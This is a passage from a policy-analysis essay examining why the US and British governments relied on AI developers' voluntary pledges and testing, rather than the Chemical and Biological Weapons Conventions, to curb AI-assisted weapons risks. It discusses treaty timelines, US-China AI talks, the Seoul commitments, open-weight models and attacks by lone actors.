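British statements on new technologies were friendly and brief. In *Statement to the 29th Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2024, Joanna Roper said that new technologies would bring the OPCW new risks and opportunities, and thanked Morocco for the Rabat conference. A year later, the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* included one sentence on emerging technologies, in which the UK praised the Director-General's leadership and looked forward to the scientific advisers' review. Neither speech proposed action on AI models. Much of both concerned Russia and Syria, where people had actually used chemical weapons.

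Other members sounded somewhat keener. In *The 30th Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), South Korea discussed AI under the conference's agenda item on emerging technologies and said it valued the advisers' attention to the subject. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported better governance of chemical weapons risks from new technologies. These positions were also general, so the United States and Britain were hardly blocking a plan that everyone else wanted.

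Public speeches are an incomplete record, and either government may have asked for more in private. Still, the governments obtained pledges from AI developers, set up institutes to test models and published advice, while their known requests to the OPCW were only for continued study. American support has since weakened even for the OPCW's traditional work. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warned in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

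### Chemical risk in company policies and tests

Developers and governments usually give chemical and biological risks equal standing formally. Executive Order 14110 named all four CBRN categories together, and many company capability thresholds do the same. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a single category for biological and chemical capabilities, and UK AISI also groups chemistry with biology in its testing.

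In practice, safety work seems to put biology first. Bengio and colleagues describe the extra safeguards that companies added to new models in 2025 as a response to fear of biological weapons in particular. Sofi criticizes safety work for concentrating on a lone attacker who engineers a pandemic. Chemical, radiological and improvised explosive attacks get much less systematic attention, Sofi argues, even though a motivated person could carry them out more easily. Sofi adds that companies publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic, but rarely explain whether it could assist a chemical attack or help someone evade export controls on ingredients.

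This is one researcher's opinion piece, and a company may run chemical tests without publishing them, since detailed results could help an attacker. The frameworks give little evidence either way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave 12 of them a median score of 18 per cent because so much was missing or vague. A threshold that covers "CBRN" as a whole doesn't show how much testing a company does for each type of weapon. Anthropic advertised for a policy manager on chemical weapons and high-yield explosives with at least five years' experience in the field, which suggests that the company thought it had more to do in this area.

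There is a reasonable case for putting biology first. A contagious disease can spread far beyond the original attack, whereas the harm from a chemical depends on how much of it the attacker can make and release. Controls on ingredients also give governments another chance to stop a chemical plot. If companies reasoned this way, the CWC may have indirectly shaped their priorities by making them less worried about chemistry. Even if that inference is correct, it would explain why developers put less effort into chemical risk, but not why governments relied on developers to address it.

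### What the comparison leaves unexplained

Weak treaties alone cannot explain why governments relied on AI developers' safeguards, because governments also relied on them for chemical weapons, which are covered by a treaty with inspectors.

Someone who favours the explanation could answer that officials had to handle the two risks together. The same model answers questions about chemistry and biology, and its developer can train it to refuse both, so it would have been awkward to refer only the chemical risk to the OPCW. The lack of a capable body for biology might therefore have led officials to rely on developers for chemistry too. This argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on how AI models work and who controls them. It also doesn't explain why governments could not have asked companies to test their models and also asked the OPCW to bring its members together to discuss the results.

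The weak-treaty explanation holds up better if it is broadened to cover both treaties. The BWC and the CWC were built around materials, facilities and the conduct of states, and neither gives anyone authority over a model's answers. On this view, the BWC's lack of verification mattered less than this shared gap. Adding verification like the CWC's would have helped governments detect a secret weapons programme, but would have left them with much the same problem over chatbots.

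The BWC's weakness can therefore explain why governments had no biological agency to consult, and perhaps why they worried more about biology, but not why they made so little use of the chemical agency they had, the OPCW. The mismatch accounts for part of that, but the OPCW could have started work on shared warning signs in 2023 without any change to the treaty, and its advisers did not propose them until 2026. Neither the US nor the British government is known to have pressed for an earlier start. This suggests reasons unrelated to either treaty's strength, such as officials' wish to act quickly and the small number of companies they had to persuade.

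## Speed, rivalry and the difficulty of a new agreement

By 2023, officials expected more capable AI models within months, while arms control treaties usually take years. This difference in speed is the simplest explanation for why they turned to AI developers, and unlike the weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, it applies equally to chemical and biological weapons. But it explains only a government's initial response. If a government still relies on developers three years later, there must be another reason.

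### How long each instrument takes

Each row below covers the period from an early formal step to when the instrument took effect or failed. The rows for AI models cover the period from one release to a later one.

| | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | British draft, July 1969 | Entry into force, March 1975 | 5 years 8 months |
| CWC | Working group in Geneva, March 1980 | Entry into force, April 1997 | 17 years |
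| US approval of the CWC | Submission to the Senate, November 1993 | Senate vote, April 1997 | 3 years 5 months |
| BWC protocol | First talks, January 1995 | Collapse, August 2001 | 6 years 7 months |
| UK Online Safety Act | White paper, April 2019 | Royal assent, October 2023 | 4 years 6 months |
| EU AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Entry into force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
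| White House company pledges | Meeting with chief executives, May 2023 | Announcement, July 2023 | 11 weeks |
| OpenAI models | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
| Anthropic models | Claude 3, March 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3½ months |

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took 17 years from the start of negotiations to its entry into force. Diplomats spent 12 of those years on the text, which they finished in 1992. It could take effect only 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which means 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate approved the CWC by 74 votes to 26, five days before it came into force, and attached 28 conditions. Two years later it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which won 48 votes. In autumn 2023 the Democrats and their allies held 51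 seats, so a treaty on AI would have needed votes from at least 16 Republicans.

Ordinary laws don't need a two-thirds vote, but they can take almost as long as some treaties. The time between generations of AI models depends on which models count, since OpenAI released several models stronger than GPT-4 before GPT-5. Even if only GPT-4 and GPT-5 count, a treaty that moved at the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention would arrive about seven model generations late.

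The comparison favours the pledges in one respect, because a pledge exists as soon as a company announces it, whereas most of the treaties and laws are dated from when they became binding. The White House obtained promises in 11 weeks, but the companies then needed more time to carry them out.

Some international rules have also come quickly. After five years of unsuccessful talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks in July 1963 to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and it was in force by October. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had changed what the leaders wanted. The UN Security Council can make rules without ratification. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked it to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and by the following April it had adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to have laws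 that keep such weapons from non-state actors. Congress also moved quickly after someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators in autumn 2001, and a law tightening control of dangerous germs was in place by June 2002.

In all these cases, something had frightened the governments. How long an agreement usually takes therefore depends partly on how much governments want one, as well as on how long the procedures take.

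### What officials said about timing

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave the fullest explanation in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned that AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build, then said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He justified this by saying that Britain believed in innovation and would always start from a presumption in favour of encouraging it, and by asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

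Of the two reasons Sunak gave for not rushing to regulate AI, only officials' limited understanding of the technology was a reason to wait. Research could improve that understanding, and in the same speech he announced the AI Safety Institute to carry out that research. The presumption in favour of innovation was "a point of principle", which would apply just as much once officials understood the technology.

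Sunak pointed out that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, and that they had incentives to compete. He said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. Although his government was acquiring expertise, it could not compel anyone to submit a model. Its testers would depend on what he called "privileged access", which the companies had granted voluntarily.

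He made a similar argument about diplomacy. He said countries had no shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to address them together without one. He therefore proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and said Britain would push for a first international statement on the nature of the risks. His remarks are evidence that a head of government thought at the time that countries would have to understand the risks in the same way before they could agree on common rules. However, he was talking about science and did not mention the BWC or the CWC.

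Governments' limited understanding of AI was some reason not to legislate, but a government does not need to understand a model fully before it requires the developer to test it for particular dangers and report the results. In 2023 nobody had an agreed measure of uplift, and Parliament would have had to decide which models a law covered and what counted as a dangerous result. Any mistakes would also have been harder to correct in a statute than in a pledge. But the White House had already asked companies that July to test for biological risks, and a law could have made the same request compulsory while leaving the test methods to regulators.

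When the White House published the companies' voluntary pledges in July 2023, it called them only a first step towards binding obligations and said that new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement would be necessary. The companies said they intended the pledges to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force. On this account, the pledges were meant to cover the period in which Congress wrote a law, but the White House made no similar promise of a treaty.

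### Rivalry with China and Russia

A new treaty would also have needed agreement among governments that were trying to weaken one another. Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022 and did not attend the Bletchley summit. On 17 October 2023, two weeks before the summit, the United States tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China. American officials would have found it awkward to slow China's AI industry while asking Beijing to accept joint controls on AI.

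Sunak nevertheless invited China, over objections at home, because he thought any serious strategy had to at least try to engage the leading AI powers. China attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the EU. The declaration recognised the risk of serious harm from frontier AI, including in biotechnology, but did not oblige anyone to test a model.

The United States and China also tried talking directly. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 summit near San Francisco to start a government dialogue on AI, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Washington sent technical experts to Geneva while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the conversation drifted into politics and trade.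 In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but The Standard reports that little further cooperation followed until 2026.

China says it prefers the treaty route, and has long called for a legally binding verification protocol to the BWC.

The United States and Britain made their clearest public refusal at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, when they declined to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that about 60 countries, including China, signed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with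 national security.

The refusals to sign the declaration are limited evidence of why governments relied on developers' safeguards. The declaration was not binding and contained no rule about weapons, so signing it would have done little to stop anyone making one. Britain's complaint about national security could be a reason for a more specific agreement on weapons, while Vance, for the United States, objected to heavy regulation in general. Both refusals also came from new governments, more than a year after the choice in 2023 to rely on developers' pledges. They help explain why nothing replaced the pledges, but not why officials originally sought them.

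Rivalry might also create new reasons to fear biological weapons. In *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 commentary for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nathan Paxton argues that leaders often react to what they suspect a rival intends. American politicians and AI executives speak of keeping a lead over China in a technology that some of them think could end humanity. Chinese leaders may take this as a threat and begin to doubt American intentions in biology too, whatever the United States is doing. Paxton's argument is speculative, but it describes a danger between states that companies would not remove by training their models to refuse harmful requests.

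### Whether an agreement on AI and biological weapons is possible

Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis in August 2026, is sceptical about a new agreement. He thinks governments must first share a perception of the threat, then agree that they need to address it, and keep the number of participants small. His model is the Cold War, when Soviet and American leaders remembered the Second World War and the Cuban Missile Crisis gave them a common fear of nuclear war that made agreements possible. He sees no equivalent shared fear today. China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear.

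Lewis also doubts that China would negotiate sincerely. An agreement without China would have limited value, he says, but China might join talks to slow American progress. In earlier talks on conventional weapons, it proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. China could use the same tactic in talks on limiting the size or ability of AI models.

His account of how agreements arise leaves out the BWC, which fits it poorly because no biological attack comparable to the missile crisis came first. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969 partly because advisers thought they had little military use, so a ban required little sacrifice. Lewis similarly describes today's biological weapons as easy to make but unpredictable and liable to infect the attacker. If so, governments would give up little by agreeing that AI must not help anyone build one. The Soviet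 programme showed that a government may still break an agreement that requires little sacrifice.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the more hopeful case on 23 September 2026, when he asked the UN Security Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He called AI the most important global security issue and said its two main risks were misuse, for example by bioterrorists, and developers losing control of their models. According to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), France convened the meeting, which was the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

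A ban aimed only at states would add little to the BWC. A ban would matter more if it required each government to make developers on its territory test their models and block this kind of help. Governments would then have to agree on what counts as adequate testing and how to check it, though a narrow subject would leave them fewer such questions to settle.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in the proposal. Anthropic already pays for safeguards against weapons misuse, and a common rule would impose similar costs on competitors, including Chinese ones. This interest isn't a reason to reject the proposal. When the company dropped its own promise to pause earlier that year, it was responding to the problem that a common rule would solve.

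Lewis and Amodei disagree less than they first appear to, because negotiators could have both the few participants Lewis wants and the narrow subject Amodei wants. They differ on where to start. Lewis rejects the UN because its membership is too diffuse, and he warns that business leaders can turn negotiations into seminars. The Security Council, however, has only 15 members. Its five permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution, are long-standing nuclear powers whose leaders Lewis says any agreement would need. Amodei was there to brief the Council, and whether any permanent member would take up his idea depended mostly on Washington and Beijing.

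### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

President Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths, but does not mention AI. A few days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

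During the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep non-state actors from getting advanced models. A similar fear had driven policy in 2023, and The Standard notes that analysts had expected AI-designed biological weapons to be a concern for both countries. But the summit produced an agreement to talk, and neither the White House fact sheet nor the Chinese announcement included such a protocol.

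Officials held the first of these talks in September as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using an existing forum probably made the meeting easier to arrange. It also put economic officials in charge of discussing AI, and the Geneva meeting in 2024 had shown how easily trade could displace technical questions.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, arriving on the day Amodei addressed the Security Council. He told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account reported by Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*. Each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match closely:

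- a dialogue in which the two countries exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November
- a channel through which they can communicate about AI incidents

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement still called it AI.

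The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole, though analysts thought the working-level contacts might stop disputes from escalating. The passages on AI do not ban using models for biological or chemical weapons, require any company to test a model, limit what models may do, or let either government check the other's developers.

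An incident channel could still be useful, though only after somebody has noticed a problem. If a Chinese company noticed someone using its model to plan an attack in the United States, a quick warning might save lives. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, two months before they signed the test ban. But in mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

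Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange could matter for weapons risks because common test methods would make a later agreement easier to write. Neither government appears to have published an account of the November round, if it took place.

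Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against its security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism. On his return, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment covers military use of AI and would not affect terrorists who use chatbots.

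The two presidents also agreed to a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration doesn't mention AI or biological weapons. The three governments could therefore agree to discuss nuclear weapons despite their rivalry, even if they agreed on little else about them.

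These events partly support Lewis. Both sides have discussed misuse but have not agreed that they need a common rule against it. He was less accurate about who was blocking an agreement. In August he described China and Russia as unwilling to discuss the issue seriously, yet in September China accepted a dialogue and an alert channel, and by November Trump was openly opposing global rules. Xi's calls for cooperation may be insincere, and he risks little by making them while Trump can be expected to refuse. The United States could test Xi's sincerity by proposing a specific rule on biological weapons.

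### The stopgap after three years

Speed is a good defence of governments' decision to accept AI developers' pledges in July 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, and no treaty could have been ready in time for its successors, whereas a company can start testing as soon as it decides to. A government that refused the pledges while it waited for a treaty would have had no protection from either one.

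By December 2026, three years and five months had passed since the pledges. The US Senate took as long to approve the CWC, and the EU took slightly less time to turn its proposed AI Act into law. Talks that began in late 2023 and moved at the pace of the original BWC negotiations would produce a treaty in force by the middle of 2029. If a treaty takes six years, a government that wants one should start negotiating early and can rely on companies in the meantime.

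A treaty need not fix every detail at the start, which weakens one possible argument for the governments' approach, that AI changes too fast for any treaty text to stay relevant. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, took effect 16 months after countries adopted it, and it lets members tighten limits on the chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement. An AI treaty could likewise set a lasting duty, such as testing whether models can help people build weapons, and leave the methods to a technical body. The comparison is not exact, because chemicals are easier to define and count than a model's abilities.

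In September 2024 the United States and Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which negotiators had written in about two years. The convention is legally binding on countries that ratify it, but it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security and has no specific rules on biological or chemical weapons. Western governments could therefore negotiate an AI treaty in a reasonable time without Russia and China, but they used the opportunity to address subjects other than these weapons.

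Sunak's argument that governments should understand AI before legislating has also weakened with time. It is more sensible to read him as saying that officials needed enough knowledge to write a useful rule, which his new institute was supposed to supply, because models will keep changing and a government that waited for complete understanding could never pass a law. After three years, a government that still says it knows too little to act should be able to name what it needs to learn.

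The reasons that have lasted are those that never depended on time pressure. One is Sunak's presumption in favour of innovation. Another is the wish to stay ahead of China, which Trump gave in September 2026 as his reason for hesitating over new guardrails, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. His executive order that June had again invited companies to cooperate instead of requiring them to. A government with these views would probably choose voluntary safeguards even if it had ten years to negotiate something stronger.

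## A few companies within reach

A government that prefers voluntary safeguards needs companies to agree to them. In 2023 very few companies could build the most capable AI models, so American and British officials could deal with nearly all of them in a single meeting.

The reasoning resembles the case for guarding plutonium and enriched uranium. Biology has no such scarce material, but anyone who wanted expert help from an AI model in 2023 needed one of the few models that might be good enough to give it. In April of that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, which is more than a terrorist cell or almost any university could spend.

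The companies were also within reach of the law. Most were American, and Google DeepMind, though American-owned, had its headquarters in London. The companies mostly kept their best models on their own computers and let users send questions over the internet. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), this lets a developer detect and disrupt misuse, repair safeguards when someone finds a weakness, ban users and withdraw a model.

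The argument requires that models be expensive to build, that their developers be in countries where Western governments have influence, and that those developers host the models themselves. Washington can do little about a model built in a country that ignores it, even if the model was expensive to build, and a developer loses most of its control over a model once it gives the model away. Officials rarely stated this reasoning, so the evidence for it is mostly whom they invited and which models they chose to cover.

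### The White House pledges of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of all eight. Under the first, each company would have its own staff and outside experts probe new models for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They would give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks (nuclear weapons aren't mentioned), including ways a model could make it easier to develop, design, acquire or use a weapon.

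The companies supported the testing with other commitments: to publish their safety evaluations as far as they responsibly could, to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased models from theft.

The testing commitment covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so the companies promised no new tests of the models people were already using. A model that was exceptional at biology but ordinary at everything else would also have fallen outside the commitment. The text's examples of the existing frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2, which came from four companies.

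The companies also did not say how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out this gap. A company could have kept its promise to test a model and still released it after finding it dangerous. The text also left open when a company should let the public download a model, a question on which the seven disagreed.

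Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum to develop common safety practices and share what they learned. Eight more companies made commitments that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They included Adobe, IBM and Salesforce, none of which was then a leading contender to build the most capable general models, so their signatures added little control over such models.

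### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The next set of promises dealt with bad test results. On 21 May 2024, as the AI Seoul Summit opened, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all seven original White House signatories and nine others, including xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI.

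The policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the terms. Each company promised to:

- assess severe risks before releasing a model and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
- refrain "in the extreme" from developing or deploying a model if no safeguard could keep it below the thresholds
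- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025

The promise not to deploy went well beyond the 2023 pledges, but each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". Companies could also withhold sensitive commercial information from the public and change their approach if they published their reasons.

The text says thresholds should be consistent with international agreements that a company's home government has joined. For most signatories, these would include the BWC and the CWC, but the text names neither treaty and no type of weapon. The next day, ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds, and their agreement did name biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

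The text defines a company's home government by where the company has its headquarters. By that definition, nine of the 16 companies had the United States as their home government and none had Britain, because DeepMind's parent company is in California. Britain had limited power over the companies whose promises it had organised.

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, ten of the 16 had published a framework for severe risks, according to a list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, and Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published none. The leading American developers had all complied, so the approach worked best where governments already had the most influence.

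### Company ideas and company interests

Capability thresholds appeared in company policies before governments adopted them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) identifies these three as the detailed policies that preceded the Seoul commitments. In the British announcement, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said the commitments would spread practices like her company's framework.

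Intergovernmental work came later. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the thresholds of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, then describes the OECD's own survey of experts. Governments had adopted the companies' method and were still discussing where to set the limits.

It is harder to say who first proposed the language on biological testing. The July 2023 pledges and President Biden's October order both describe the danger as lower barriers to making or using a weapon. The companies may have supplied that idea, or White House staff may have written it into both documents.

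Critics accused the companies of shaping the rules to suit themselves. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying to capture regulation of the industry. On this view, established companies wanted strict rules that would burden competitors, especially those that, like Meta, let people download their models.

The promises fit a different complaint better, that companies offered weak commitments to put off stronger laws. The 2023 testing pledge exempted existing models and avoided the question on which the companies disagreed. The Seoul terms let each company choose its own limits. Neither would have kept a small competitor out of the market. Ee and O'Brien wondered at the time whether the White House pledges would help bring about regulation or hinder it.

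A government that asks for voluntary promises can get only the terms companies will accept, even if everyone involved is sincere. Terms that favour the companies therefore don't prove that the companies dictated them.

The companies' defenders could reply that nobody else had the knowledge or access to do the work. Unreleased models were on company computers, and few officials knew how to test them. Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto professor quoted in the British announcement, said the public and government leaders could not see enough to assess and reduce the risks.

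That was a good reason in 2023 to have companies run tests and disclose the results, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much danger was acceptable. Drug companies test their own products, but a regulator decides whether they may sell them. AI companies also knew more about their models than about weapons, while governments had decades of expertise in weapons. The White House text itself called for independent specialists.

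Being so few also gives the companies power over the governments that depend on them. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few firms, as Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026).

### Where control has slipped

Chinese open-weight models have put capable AI beyond any developer's supervision. In June 2026 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models tested. Users who run it themselves can also remove its safeguards. Estimates of the American lead depend on the test. That spring, CAISI (2026) had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about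 eight months behind, while the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from three in its earlier measurement. On cyber skills, UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed from between six and ten months to between four and seven, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. The lead is therefore short, though it may no longer be shrinking. None of these figures measures biological ability separately. But GPT-5.2 came out seven months after Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with added weapons safeguards. Downloadable models have therefore probably passed Claude Opus 4 in general ability.

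Specialised biological design tools were never concentrated in the same way. Researchers train them on data such as protein structures and genetic sequences, then use them to design proteins and drugs or predict a virus's properties. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogues 1,196 AI models in biology, mostly released since September 2024, and finds that universities produced the vast majority of those publicly documented. Of the frontier language models in the catalogue, 95 per cent had documented safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other models.

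Cost accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs for biology models cost millions of dollars and use about a hundredth of the computing power of a frontier run. The smallest take roughly a day on one graphics processor. Epoch AI thinks the supply of good data limits progress more than computing power does. The most widely used source, the Protein Data Bank, is public. Officials who wanted to repeat the July 2023 meeting for these tools would have to invite research groups from many countries.

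American officials recognised the difference. President Biden's order set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the computing power it set for general models. Even this lower threshold would have covered only tools near the top of Epoch AI's range. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The low figure for safeguards somewhat overstates the danger. Many of these tools do harmless work and may need no safeguards, and Epoch AI counted only safeguards that developers had documented. Companies are also more prominent among the 72 models Epoch AI considers notable. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reports that more companies now offer biological design through websites or other managed services, which gives them some of the control that language model developers have. But competitors can copy a restricted tool quickly.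 An open-source rival to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of how proteins and other molecules interact, appeared within six months, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*.

Design tools have so far been less useful to novices, who may not know what to ask for or how to make the result. AI agents could change that, because they can plan a task and operate other software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines the risks of combining agents with these tools. A company that hosts the agent may be able to see and stop a dangerous request, even when a university built the tool, but nobody can do so if the user runs the agent privately.

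### The premise in late 2026

A few American companies still make the strongest models, so officials who want to know what the next generation can do have only those companies to ask. Staying at the frontier has also become more expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release.

But someone planning an attack needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. Plutonium remains hard to make, whereas other developers can match a given level of AI ability within months, usually more cheaply. Controlling the most advanced models therefore delays access to dangerous help, but not for long.

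That delay helps defenders less in biology than in computer security. UK AISI describes it as time for cyber defenders to prepare. A company can repair vulnerable software in weeks, but new vaccines, better disease detection and wider screening of DNA orders can take years.

Western governments' jurisdiction over AI developers has weakened too. The US government can't compel a developer in Beijing to keep a model on its own computers. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* (2026), argues that the United States and China should work towards common norms for open-source models. That would require cooperation between states, which governments had been able to postpone by dealing directly with companies.

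The premise was sound for general-purpose models in 2023 and is now only partly true. It explains the original choice better than the weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention does, because the same few companies controlled models that could answer questions about both chemistry and biology. It explains why governments went to those companies but not why they settled for promises, since a small group of large firms, mostly under one country's jurisdiction, would also have been unusually easy to regulate by law.

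## The focus on terrorists and lone actors

Dealing with companies also made sense because the attackers officials had in mind were terrorists and lone individuals. A government with a weapons programme already has experts and laboratories, so a chatbot that explains microbiology adds little. A terrorist cell or a lone individual may have a motive but no training. If a model's main danger is that it makes up for this lack of training, the company that runs it can refuse to give such people the help they want.

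This argument depends on models helping people without expertise. Researchers have tested whether they do several times since 2023, with results that depend heavily on what they measured. The argument also assumes that treaties can't deal with people who act without a government's authority, which is mostly wrong as a matter of law.

### The attacker without expertise

American and British documents from 2023 describe this attacker in similar terms. Executive Order 14110 expressed concern about "non-experts", and the British introduction to the Bletchley summit named non-state actors. In an assessment of generative AI published days before the summit, British officials warned that the technology could help "non-state violent actors" gather knowledge for attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. They expected that an attacker would still need components, equipment and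 tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a job and seldom write down. But they thought these obstacles had been getting easier to overcome and that AI could speed up the process.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave much the same reason for their research at RAND, an American policy institute. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, they wrote that AI raised particular concerns because it was "accessible to nonstate actors and individuals".

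Past attacks support the idea that most attackers lack the necessary skill. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had money, property and members with graduate training in science. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Tokyo, but it used a strain found in animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have died. Its chemical attacks were deadlier, killing about 20 people in all when members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

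The American anthrax letters of 2001 contained material of much higher quality. They killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had sent them alone. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, one professional anthrax researcher made a weapon that a wealthy sect had been unable to make.

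Neither case involved an amateur, though, since Aum recruited scientists and Ivins was a scientist himself. Good advice might have corrected some of Aum's mistakes, but others came from working in haste and in secret, which advice could not have fixed. The cases are stronger evidence that expertise matters than that a complete beginner could acquire enough of it from a chatbot.

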